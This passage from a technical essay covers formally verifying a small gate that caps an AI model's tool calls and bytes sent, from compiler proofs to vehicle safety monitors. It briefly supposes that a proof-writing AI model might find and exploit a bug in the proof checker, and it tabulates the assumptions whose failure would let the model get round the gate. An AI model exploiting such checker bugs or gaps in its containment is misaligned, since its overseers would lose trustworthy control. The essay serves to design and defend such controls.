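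They worry less about Rocq's kernel, even though people have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. Such a bug would do damage only if it let the developers prove a false theorem by mistake, in code that looked harmless and failed too rarely for tests to catch. That seems very unlikely for a team acting in good faith.

### CakeML and a compiler for Dafny

The gate could also be written in CakeML, a functional language similar to Standard ML. Its compiler is proved correct down to machine code in HOL4, another proof assistant. CakeML's developers also compiled the compiler with itself inside HOL4, which gives them a theorem about the compiler's own machine code and avoids the extraction step that CompCert relies on. The compiler's correctness theorem allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, which is tolerable for a gate because a stopped gate lets nothing through.

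*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) presents a translation from Dafny to CakeML that is proved correct. Dafny suits this kind of software, and Amazon Web Services has used it to rebuild its cloud authorization engine. But neither Dafny's standard compiler nor its verifier has a correctness proof, and researchers have found bugs in both that undermine their guarantees.

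The new compiler removes assertions, gives every variable a unique name and translates the result into CakeML. It turns each loop into a function that calls itself as its last action, and each early return into an exception. The Dafny definition evaluates expressions from left to right and CakeML from right to left, so the compiler must ensure that the difference never changes a result.

Nezamabadi and colleagues also verified a replacement for the part of Dafny that turns annotated code into verification conditions. They proved that if the conditions are true, the program meets its specification. Frama-C has no such proof for the verification conditions it generates.

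In their subset of Dafny, numbers are mathematical integers that never wrap, so a gate with the original test, u + n ≤ 10,000, would be correct. But the subset has only integers, booleans, strings and arrays, and an unproved front end still reads the Dafny file. The team compiled and ran 18 examples, including binary search, which is enough for a gate but far less than a whole agent harness needs.

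### Checking a single compilation

Many projects will not give up GCC, which supports more processors than CompCert and usually produces faster code. They can keep it if they use translation validation, in which a validator compares the source with the compiled code and tries to show that this one compilation was correct. Leroy points out that no program can decide this in every case, so a sound validator must sometimes reject correctly compiled code.

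Here is how a compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, might translate the second half of the repaired gate, after the check on the tool. Register a0 holds the address of the gate's data and a2 holds the size of the request:

```
lw    a5, 0(a0)         # load the running total
li    a4, 10000
sub   a4, a4, a5        # remaining allowance
bltu  a4, a2, refuse    # refuse if it is less than the request
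add   a5, a5, a2
sw    a5, 0(a0)         # store the new total
li    a0, 1
ret
```

The compiler has reversed the test, so the machine code jumps to refuse a request and otherwise continues to the code that allows it. A validator can turn both versions into formulas about 32-bit numbers and use an SMT solver to search for a total and a size for which they give different results. The solver does not have to try all 2<sup>64</sup> pairs one by one. If the compiler had emitted `blt`, the signed version of the jump, the solver could return the 4,294,960,000-byte request as a counterexample.

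In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein applied this method to the seL4 kernel and extended its proof from about 9,500 lines of C to the binary produced by an unmodified version of GCC. A tool inside HOL4 converted the machine code of each function into a mathematical description and proved that the description was accurate. SMT solvers then did most of the comparison with the C code. With GCC's first level of optimisation, the method handled every function that the C proof covered, and with the second it handled most of them. Like the C proof, it left out the kernel's assembly routines.

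With a validator, users of the seL4 binary no longer had to trust GCC, but they did have to trust the solvers and the tools that prepared the formulas. Leroy's remedy is to prove the validator correct. An unproved compiler combined with a proved validator gives guarantees as strong as those of a verified compiler.

### Proving the binary directly

A proof can also be about the machine code directly, without using the C code. The eight instructions above have their own triple, whose precondition is that a0 holds the gate's address and the total stored at that address is at most 10,000. The proof goes through the instructions one at a time, as a VST proof goes through C statements. Arithmetic always wraps at this level, so overflow is never undefined. But the variable names and types are gone, so someone has to work out which register holds which value. This used to be impractical for long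 programs.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that AI models had changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes open-source libraries, meaning it runs them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a function that receives bytes and passes them to the library.

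The team turned these fuzz tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that a compiled RISC-V program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can test only a sample of them. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

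The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. If that ratio held for the gate, the eight instructions above would need fewer than 300 lines, about as many as Appel wrote for the ten-line counter in SHA-256. The estimate is rough because real binaries also contain library code.

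The attempt also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for bugs it found. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for those it could not prove.

The theorems rule out failed assertions as well as crashes, which matters for the gate because the original version, with the wrap-around bug, never crashes. A programmer can write a test that reads a sequence of requests from its input, calls `allow` on each, adds up the permitted sizes in a 64-bit number and fails if the sum exceeds 10,000. The original gate fails this test on a request for 9,000 bytes followed by one for 4,294,960,000. For the repaired gate, proving that the test never fails means proving the byte limit. At five bytes per request, an input under 64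 megabytes can hold about 13 million requests.

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. In a separate part of the project, it wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust and verified it with Verus. That proof covered the source code. The team also compared the interpreter with the standard one on 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases.

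The binary theorems hold within a model of the machine that includes the Linux behaviour the programs depend on. In that model, each program has a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and all its library code in one file. The model doesn't cover hardware faults or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, so the binaries they run are mostly not the ones with proofs.

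### A proof for an ordinary Linux program

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a step towards verifying the programs people actually run. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 modelled 64-bit x86 in Lean and proved a theorem about a complete program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proof covers the program from its launch by Linux until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output.

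Much of the difficulty came from code that the C library adds to a program. Before reaentering a program's `main` function, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller library in the Anthropic study. It also chooses among several versions of common functions to suit the processor. The version of its string-comparison function that the proof had to cover has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the musl version on RISC-V.

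The theorem therefore assumes the processor in the team's development machine. Among other things, it also assumes that requests to Linux for memory always succeed and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. If a company moved a verified gate to a server with a different processor, glibc might select a version of a function that the proof doesn't cover. A gate could avoid most of this by not using glibc.

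The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck before it reaches `main`, but limits what it may output in that case. It guarantees the specified ending only for runs that reach `main`. This is acceptable for a gate that has to approve a request before anything happens, though an ordinary user might find it strange.

Proofs about binaries can also cover much richer properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging system, in machine code for 64-bit ARM processors. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify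 a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the binary was a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library.

### Choosing a route for the gate

All of these routes depend on the specification, a proof checker and a description of the processor. They differ in what else they require:

| | C proof and CompCert | C proof and translation validation | Proof about the binary |
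|---|---|---|---|
| Also trusted | extractor, OCaml compiler, assembler, linker, unproved library code | validator and solvers, unless proved; unproved library code | model of the operating system |
| Work for a new program | proof about the C code | proof about the C code, then a mostly automatic check | proof about every instruction that can run |
| After a change of compiler settings | recompile | run the validator again | repair or replace the proof |
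| Properties | any property of behaviour proved for the C code | the same | absence of crashes in most cases, full function in some |

Proving the binary itself leaves the fewest pieces of software to trust, which matters in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a zlib implementation proved correct in Lean uncovered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved support code included in compiled Lean programs. A proof about the whole binary would have had to cover that code too.

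Having an AI model write the proof also means relying more on the proof checker. Monniaux and Boulmé were relaxed about bugs in Rocq's kernel because they assumed that CompCert's developers would not go looking for them. That assumption is less reassuring for a model that keeps trying until the kernel accepts its proof, especially if nobody reads the 600,000 lines it writes, because the model might come across a kernel bug and use it. Rocq comes with a separate program that rechecks finished proofs. Running it would be an easy precaution, though the check is only partly independent.

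Most of the work on a verified compiler goes into building it. Leroy and his colleagues had worked on CompCert for five years when he described it, and its correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Later users benefit without repeating that work. With proofs about binaries, only the processor model and the general lemmas can be reused, and most of the work must be repeated for each program.

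A proof about the binary may also need repair with each new version. If a developer changes one line of C, only the proofs that depend on that line need repair, and CompCert's theorem covers the new binary at once. A new version of GCC can change registers and addresses throughout a binary even when the source is unchanged, and this breaks any proof that refers to them.

People used to structure proofs carefully so that they would be easy to repair after a change. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, explains that this may matter less if an AI model can simply write a new proof, because once the statement is right, any valid proof of it is enough. Langley adds that complicated proofs can still exhaust the checker's memory, so proofs with hundreds of thousands of lines may remain awkward for software that changes every day.

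A proof about the binary can also cover properties that a proof about the C code cannot carry through the compiler. For the mbedTLS generator, the theorem could require that the array contain only zeros after its last use, which would be impossible to prove if the compiler had deleted the clearing step.

For a gate of a dozen lines that rarely changes, a proof about the binary now looks practical, and its smaller trusted base is a good reason to prefer it. The team that deploys the gate would not need to trust whoever compiled it. Leroy describes an older idea, proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the recipient can check. A company could likewise receive a gate's binary and its proof from a supplier, read the theorem statement and run the checker itself. For larger parts of the wrapper that change every week, a C proof with a verified compiler may still be easier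 to maintain.

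## Joining the proofs into one theorem

Engineers who verify the gate in C end up with one proof that relates the C program to the specification and another that relates the machine code to the C program. Anyone relying on the gate would rather have a single theorem that relates the machine code to the specification.

Refinement makes this easy in principle. Let Beh(X) be the set of behaviours that X can have, and let Spec be the set that the specification permits:

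```
Beh(machine code) ⊆ Beh(C program)       (compiler's theorem)
Beh(C program)    ⊆ Spec                 (proof about the C code)
----------------------------------
Beh(machine code) ⊆ Spec
```

The C program appears twice in the premises but not in the conclusion. To understand the conclusion, a reader has to know what the specification permits and how the processor executes instructions, but can ignore the C code, the definition of C, the separation logic and the compiler. Ye and colleagues make this point about their random-number generator, for which the definition of C is only an internal interface between VST and CompCert.

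A mistake in the shared definition of C can make one of the two proofs impossible, but it can't make the conclusion false. Suppose the definition ignored wrap-around and let unsigned sums grow without limit. The C proof would then succeed for the original gate, despite its faulty test `u + n <= 10000`. But the compiler's proof would fail, because the processor's add instruction wraps and would give a different result from the C program.

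### Adding links at the top

A chain of proofs can also start above the functional specification. The seL4 Foundation's *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V* describes a theorem, proved for the kernel's specification, that no application can modify data without authorisation. The C code behaves as the specification requires and the machine code behaves as the C code does, so the binary has the property too.

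The top theorem for HMAC-DRBG states that the generator's output is pseudorandom, meaning that an attacker with realistic computing time has almost no chance of telling it from truly random bits. Ye and colleagues had two versions of the US standard in Rocq, one for the proof about the C code and one for the security proof, and they proved by induction that the two are equivalent. Without that equivalence proof, a mistake in translating the standard could have left them with correct proofs about two different generators. Rocq then checked the whole chain from pseudorandomness down to assembly language, including the earlier proofs about HMAC and SHA-256.

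With that extra link, nobody has to trust the standard itself, which may be flawed. The US National Security Agency allegedly placed a backdoor in Dual EC, a standard generator. A C program could implement Dual EC perfectly and still produce numbers that someone can predict. Ye and colleagues recount that Petcher attempted a similar security proof for Dual EC and ended up with a theorem that could not be proved.

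The HMAC-DRBG theorem assumes that the generator starts from a truly random state and that SHA-256's inner function has certain security properties that nobody knows how to prove. The security proof leaves out the functions that initialise and reseed the generator. The generator's code comes from mbedTLS and the HMAC code from OpenSSL, so the theorem applies to a program that combines code from two libraries.

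### Where two proofs fail to meet

The argument works only if both premises are about the same set Beh(C program). *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues) presents Parfait, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, small devices that hold secret keys and sign messages. Parfait uses one tool to generate C code and CompCert to compile it, and each has its own definition of C. The researchers assume that the two definitions give the same results for the code in question. They also rewrote CompCert's definition of assembly language for a different verification tool and assume that the copy matches. They support these assumptions with pen-and-paper arguments rather than machine-checked proofs, so the intermediate definitions still have to be trusted. seL4's chain has a similar weakness, because its C proof is in Isabelle while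 the comparison with the binary relies on HOL4 and SMT solvers.

Two correct proofs can also rely on different definitions of the same number. Suppose the parser's specification defines n as the number of characters in a request, while the gate's specification defines it as the number of bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, a character takes up to four bytes, so a session of 10,000 characters could send out 40,000 bytes. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, recommend verifying the layers on both sides of an interface against one formal model of it, which would expose this kind of mistake.

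Another gap remains when code calls unverified code. A VST proof about a function assumes that the functions it calls meet their specifications, which may be unproven for functions in the C library or the operating system. *Pushing the Limits of Compiler Verification* (Mullen, 2018) describes Œuf, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. Its guarantee covers only calls whose arguments have the memory layout the compiler expects. In one example, a C program reads two numbers from the user and passes them to a compiled function through an unverified conversion library. If that library turned 9,000 into 900, the function would run correctly but on the wrong number.

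CompCert's original theorem covers only complete programs. If a company compiles the gate with CompCert and the parser with GCC, the theorem doesn't cover the linked program. Researchers have extended it to separately compiled modules, but the extended theorems still cover only behaviour.

### A usable interface for compiled code

Abate, Liotati and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation*, explain why theorems about behaviour may not be enough. They consider a library component that adds 1 to a variable. At the source level, its specification is {x ↦ n} x := x + 1 {x ↦ n + 1}. By the frame rule, a caller also knows that the component leaves another variable y alone. The compiled version looks like this, where a<sub>x</sub> is the address that holds x:

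```
load  r0, a_x
mov   r1, 1
add   r0, r0, r1
store a_x, r0
```

This code makes no system calls, so a theorem about observable behaviour reveals almost nothing about it. Someone who wants to call the compiled component needs to know where x is, which registers the code overwrites, and whether it touches the memory that holds y. The gate's `allow` function has the same problem, since it makes no system calls either. What the caller needs is a triple about the machine code:

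```
{ r0 ↦ u0 * r1 ↦ u1 * a_x ↦ n }
         compiled code
{ r0 ↦ n+1 * r1 ↦ 1 * a_x ↦ n+1 }
```

Abate and colleagues derive this triple from the source proof, though one could also prove it by hand. They use a simulation that tracks ownership as well as values. Reading x in the source must match loading from a<sub>x</sub> in the compiled code, and writing x must match storing there. The register operations in between match nothing in the source, so the source program takes no step during them. The simulation allows only finitely many of these operations in a row, for the same reason that branch tunnelling needed a number that falls with each skipped jump.

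Their theorem uses weakest preconditions. WP(c, Q) is the weakest condition on the starting state which guarantees that c does not go wrong and that Q holds if c finishes. In simplified form, the theorem is:

```
Corr * WP(c, Q)   ⊢   WP(compiled c, Corr * Q)
```

The symbol ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. Corr owns the registers that the compiled code uses and the memory cell of each variable in c, and it requires each cell to hold its variable's value in the source proof. So if Q includes x ↦ n + 1, the cell at a<sub>x</sub> must hold n + 1. Because Corr owns no other memory, the frame rule applies to the compiled code, and y keeps its value.

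The method also works for modules compiled separately. In one example, two functions in different modules call each other until a shared counter reaches zero. Both have the same contract, in which the caller hands over the counter with any value and gets it back at zero. The proof of each function assumes the other's contract. This circular reasoning is sound because every call takes at least one step, which allows induction on the number of steps. After compilation and linking, the theorem guarantees that the counter's memory cell ends at zero.

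All of this is proved in Rocq, but for two very small languages. Both use natural numbers of any size, so the gate's wrap-around bug couldn't occur in them. The compiler doesn't optimise, the assembly language has no stack, and callers must assume that a call may overwrite every register in a shared pool. The theorem for linked programs also applies only if this compiler produced every module. For now, the simplest way to avoid the problem is to verify the gate as a complete program.

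### Properties that need a further proof

Refinement preserves every safety property of traces. A trace is the sequence of observable events in a run, and a safety property is one that can only be violated at a specific point in a run. The byte limit is a safety property because any run that exceeds it does so at a particular transfer. If no trace of the C program contains a violation, no trace of the machine code does either.

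Secrecy is different because it concerns more than one run at a time. If the specification let the gate signal approval with any nonzero number, the compiled code could return part of a secret key as that number. Each run would satisfy the specification, but an observer could compare runs and learn the key. The gate's actual specification prevents this by requiring exactly 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so the answers reveal nothing beyond what the requests and the rule determine.

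The running time can still reveal a secret. Suppose a gate compares a 16-byte password with the model's guess and stops at the first wrong byte. By measuring the time, an attacker can find the bytes one at a time in at most 4,096 guesses, instead of trying up to 256<sup>16</sup> passwords. A programmer can prevent this by making the gate always compare all 16 bytes. But a compiler might restore the early exit as an optimisation, and a theorem about behaviour would not rule that out.

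Some compiler proofs cover timing leaks. Bedrock2 is a C-like language with a verified compiler, and *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) extends the compiler's correctness proof to carry constant-time guarantees down to RISC-V machine code. Even then, the processor can undermine these guarantees. Athalye and colleagues mention that the ARM Cortex-M3 takes longer to multiply some numbers than others, so code without secret-dependent branches may still leak secrets on that processor.

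Parfait therefore checks timing on the circuit itself. Its proofs require an emulator, a program that imitates the device's output on every wire in every clock cycle. The emulator has no access to the secrets and can only query the specification, so if it imitates the device perfectly, the wires carry no information beyond what the specification reveals. Athalye and colleagues proved that this relation between device and specification is transitive, so proofs across several levels of description can be chained together, as in ordinary refinement.

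One device verified this way signs certificates, with 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware description. The specification has about 40 lines, and people must also trust about 100 lines describing how to communicate with the device. Checking the hardware part took 80 hours of computing time. The guarantee makes the device slower, at 1.1 signatures per second with its software compiled by CompCert, when it would make 8.1 with GCC. The guarantee doesn't cover power consumption, temperature or radio emissions.

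Stack use needs attention because CompCert's definition of assembly language gives programs an unlimited stack, while a real stack can overflow into other data. Parfait's circuit-level check would catch such an overflow. The gate doesn't use recursion, so a bound on its stack use should be easy to prove.

### Chains that reach towards the hardware

The correctness proof of CertiKOS, a kernel for multicore computers, joins many smaller proofs. In 2016 researchers at Yale verified about 6,500 lines of the kernel's C and assembly code. They divided it into dozens of layers, proved that each one refines the layer above, and used a modified CompCert that can compile the layers separately. The combined proof stops at assembly language, so the assembler, the boot loader and the description of the hardware remained in the trusted base.

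CakeML's developers extended their chain of proofs to hardware in 2019 by designing and verifying a simple processor called Silver. They proved in HOL4 that compiled programs, including the CakeML compiler itself, run correctly on it. The theorem ends at a description of the circuit in Verilog, a hardware design language. They ran the circuit on a configurable chip and had to trust the tools that configured the chip. VeriPhy, a system for building vehicle controllers, also relies on CakeML for the last step in its own chain of proofs.

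Silver has its own instruction set. Erbsen and colleagues objected in 2021 that earlier chains had made the task easier by using invented instruction sets and unrealistic input and output. Their own system switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network messages. The application, device drivers, Bedrock2 compiler and RISC-V processor form one mathematical object in Rocq, with a single proof that the system meets its specification. Users still have to trust the specification, Rocq's kernel, the model of the outside devices, and the tools that turn the processor's description into a circuit.

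In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified all the software on a small server that flips one bit when it receives a properly authenticated message. This chain stops at machine code, but it joins more kinds of proof. Some parts are mathematical functions, others are C-like programs, and a few are machine code verified directly. The final theorem is stated only in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic-curve cryptography, which the server uses to authenticate messages, so a reader doesn't have to understand the tools in between. Erbsen and colleagues also report that the proof includes fixed limits on memory use, which CompCert's theorem would not provide. The remaining assumptions are about the processor, the network hardware and Rocq's kernel.

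The proof of xv6 leaves out the compiler, because *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves its theorem about the bytes of the kernel and of several programs that run on it. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The paper also proves that system calls work, which most proofs about applications only assume. The kernel has 6,657 lines of source code and 8,725 instructions, and the whole proof has about 1.6 million lines.

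That theorem is a safety property, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print. The theorem doesn't establish that one process cannot leak data to another. It also relies on the official RISC-V model and on the researchers' own model of memory and devices. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model, which shows that the description at the bottom of a chain of proofs needs checking too.

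In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports the project that spans the widest range of layers. In five weeks, one researcher directed AI agents that produced an application, a verified compiler, a small multitasking system and a RISC-V processor design, which he submitted for manufacture. The compiler and its proofs take 5,067 lines of Lean, and the multitasking system and application take another 11,001.

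The hardware end of this chain is weaker than the title suggests. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to some generated parts of the circuit. Other tools check that later versions of the design are equivalent to earlier ones, using solvers whose results Lean does not verify. In the design as first submitted, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits) came from parts generated by code with Lean proofs. AI agents had written the hardware description for the other 614. No physical chip existed when Hickey wrote, and the manufacturer expected to deliver one in May 2027. The speed is impressive, but Hickey's chain is a series of checks of different strengths rather than one theorem.

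Only Parfait, among these software-to-hardware chains, shows that the hardware does not leak secrets. Athalye and colleagues note that earlier chains proved only a form of functional correctness. That may be acceptable for the gate, because its rule is about what it allows and its running total need not be secret.

### The theorem for the gate

To have any observable behaviour, the gate needs a main program:

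```c
int main(void) {
    struct gate g = { 0 };
    unsigned int tool, n;
    for (;;) {
        tool = next_tool();
        n = next_size();
        decide(allow(&g, tool, n));
    }
}
```

The functions `next_tool` and `next_size` fetch the parser's numbers, and `decide` passes the answer to the tool runner. An observer can see only these three calls.

Because the loop never ends, we could prove a Hoare triple for `main` with any postcondition, so the rule has to go into the precondition of `decide`. The program may call `decide(1)` only if the latest request names a permitted tool and the sizes of all allowed requests, including this one, add up to at most 10,000. The proof must establish this condition before every call, which it can do using the triple for `allow` and the invariant on the total.

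Joining this proof to the compiler's theorem gives the following result, where an allowed request is one that the gate answers with `decide(1)`:

```
For every run of the gate's machine code on the processor model,
whatever values next_tool and next_size return,
at every moment of the run:

   every allowed request names read_file or search, and
   the sizes of all allowed requests add up to at most 10,000.
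```

The statement doesn't mention C, the variable `used` or the function `allow`. A direct proof about the binary could establish the same statement. The words "whatever values" express the arbitrary-output assumption, which is that the model could emit anything, so the theorem doesn't rely on any facts about the model.

It does rely on facts about everything else. Further proofs could replace several of these assumptions, since many of them concern ordinary software:

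| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The rule is the one people wanted | The gate correctly enforces a limit that is too generous |
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | The theorem itself may be false |
| The processor works as its model describes, without faults | One flipped bit could lower the total from 9,000 to 808 |
| The assembler, linker and loader put the right instructions in memory (a proof about the binary needs only the loader) | The processor runs a program that has no proof |
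| The stack has enough room (a proof about the binary can include this) | The gate overwrites other data |
| No other code can write to the gate's memory | A stray write resets the total to zero |
| One copy of the gate runs for the whole session | A restart gives the model another 10,000 bytes |
| The gate handles one request at a time | Two threads both read a total of 9,000 and each allow 1,000 bytes, so 11,000 leave |
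| The parser reports the right tool and size | The gate approves a request that differs from the one the tool runner carries out |
| The tool runner obeys `decide` and sends no more than n bytes | A refused request goes ahead, or an allowed one sends too much |
| Complete mediation holds | The model's requests cause effects that the gate never sees |

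## Verified monitors around untrusted vehicle controllers

The gate's theorem holds for any numbers the parser passes on. Control engineers have worked towards similar guarantees for more than two decades, because the best controller for an aircraft or a car is often too complicated to verify. They let that controller operate the vehicle while a small, trusted program checks its commands and takes over when one could cause a crash. For one small robot, researchers proved such a monitor correct from the laws of motion down to machine code, so that monitor is the closest precedent for a verified gate around an AI model.

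### The Simplex architecture

Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified component that cannot add, change or delete items. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

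A steering command often has no such test of correctness, but it is enough to check that a simple controller could still recover the vehicle after the command. The Simplex architecture therefore has an untrusted controller, a simple fallback controller, and a switching rule that rejects any command that might put the vehicle in a state from which the fallback could not recover it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

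According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software, and that the fallback runs on time and works correctly despite those faults. Mehmood et al. (2021) remove the need to prove the fallback correct beforehand. Their fallback controller supplies a sequence of commands in advance, and the switching software checks the sequence at run time.

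### A braking rule

A car travelling at speed v approaches a stationary obstacle d metres ahead. It brakes at a rate b and accelerates at no more than A. The reaction time t is the longest time between two consecutive decisions by the controller.

A braking car needs v²/2b metres to stop, so the monitor has to maintain the invariant v²/2b ≤ d. Braking always preserves it, because each metre the car travels while braking reduces the distance it still needs by one metre. Acceleration is riskier. In the worst case, the car accelerates fully for the whole reaction time and only then brakes:

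```
distance covered while accelerating:   v·t + A·t²/2
speed at the end:                      v + A·t
distance then needed to stop:          (v + A·t)²/2b

allow acceleration only if   d ≥ v·t + A·t²/2 + (v + A·t)²/2b
```

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same inequality for a train that must stop before a certain point on the track.

Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and has a reaction time of half a second. In that half second it can cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s, and it then needs 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor therefore requires a gap of at least 54.35 metres. If the gap is exactly that, the car has 44.1 metres left after half a second of full acceleration, so the invariant holds and the car can still stop in time.

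If the gap were 50 metres and the monitor allowed the acceleration anyway, the car would have only 39.75 metres left. It would hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h.

The monitor has to calculate the effect of a command before the command reaches the engine. A monitor that only checks whether the gap is above zero raises the alarm at the moment of the collision. Checking the invariant on the current state is also too late. With a 50-metre gap, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the check passes, but after half a second of acceleration, braking at 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision.

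### From a proved model to a run-time test

Deriving this inequality by hand is easy, but real vehicles have more cases and more room for mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method that derives the test from a proved model of the vehicle. The model is a program in differential dynamic logic, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. In simplified notation, the car's model is:

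```
repeat any number of times:
    either   a := −b
    or       if d ≥ v·t + A·t²/2 + (v + A·t)²/2b, then a := A
    for at most t seconds, while v ≥ 0:   d′ = −v,   v′ = a
```

Here a is the car's acceleration, and d′ and v′ are the rates at which the gap and the speed change. The model doesn't specify when the car brakes or accelerates, so one proof covers every controller that stays within these options. An engineer uses KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic, to prove that if the invariant holds at the start, the gap never falls below zero, however many times the loop repeats. This statement is much like a Hoare triple.

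The controller in the actual car may be a neural network that bears no resemblance to this model. ModelPlex starts from the question of whether some run of the model's controller could have produced the network's command. Answering it directly would mean searching through the model's possible runs while the car is moving. ModelPlex instead applies proof rules in advance that turn the choice into an "or", the test into an "and", and each assignment into an equation. Only arithmetic remains, where d⁺, v⁺ and a⁺ are the values after the controller has run:

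```
d⁺ = d  and  v⁺ = v  and
( a⁺ = −b   or   (a⁺ = A  and  d ≥ v·t + A·t²/2 + (v + A·t)²/2b) )
```

KeYmaera X produces a proof that if the monitor's formula is true for a command, the model permits that command. The model's safety proof then applies to the command, whichever controller issued it. Evaluating the formula takes time proportional to its length, so even a slow processor can do it many times a second.

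That formula is a controller monitor. ModelPlex can also generate a model monitor, which compares successive sensor readings with the equations of motion. If a car at 20 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and the next reading is 23 m/s instead of 21 m/s, something in the model is wrong and the safety proof no longer applies.

### VeriPhy, link by link

ModelPlex's formulas use exact real numbers, which a processor cannot store. VeriPhy was built to solve this problem and produce machine code, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates it on a small robot in a corridor. The robot may drive at any speed up to its maximum if the gap ahead is at least as long as the distance it could cover before the next decision. Otherwise it must stop. At 25 cm/s with up to 220 milliseconds between decisions,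 that distance is 5.5 cm. The model treats stopping as instantaneous, which is reasonable for such a slow robot.

The chain begins with a KeYmaera X proof that the modelled robot never drives into an obstacle. ModelPlex supplies the monitors for a complete control program. In each cycle, the program gets a speed from the untrusted controller, checks it, and replaces it with zero if the check fails. It sends the result to the motors, reads the sensors, and checks that the robot's motion is consistent with the model. A second proof shows that this program is safe whatever speeds the untrusted controller outputs. Bohrer and colleagues call the program a sandbox, although it checks actions instead of restricting resources.

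The next link replaces each exact number with a pair of 32-bit integers that lie on either side of it. A sum that leaves the 32-bit range becomes infinity instead of wrapping round, so the byte-counting gate's bug could not occur here. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the gap is somewhere between 5.4 and 5.6 cm and the rule requires 5.5 cm, the answer is unknown, and the program stops the robot. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that a comparison that is true for the pairs is also true for the exact numbers.

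This link involves two proof assistants, so their definitions might not match. The team therefore exported the KeYmaera X proofs, which have around 200,000 steps, and rechecked them with a separate program. A proof in Isabelle shows that this program accepts only true statements if the arithmetic facts used in the KeYmaera X proofs are correct. Rechecking the robot's proof took 6.5 seconds.

The remaining proofs are in HOL4. One shows that a CakeML program does only what the control program permits, and the CakeML compiler's theorem extends this to machine code. The combined theorem guarantees that the robot is in a safe state as long as the machine code has not reported a violation of the model or run out of memory.

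Some parts of the chain are still unproved. Bohrer and colleagues translated definitions from Isabelle to HOL4 by hand, and they trust a handwritten parser for the exported proofs and a solver for the arithmetic. They also assume that the sensor and motor drivers work and that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory.

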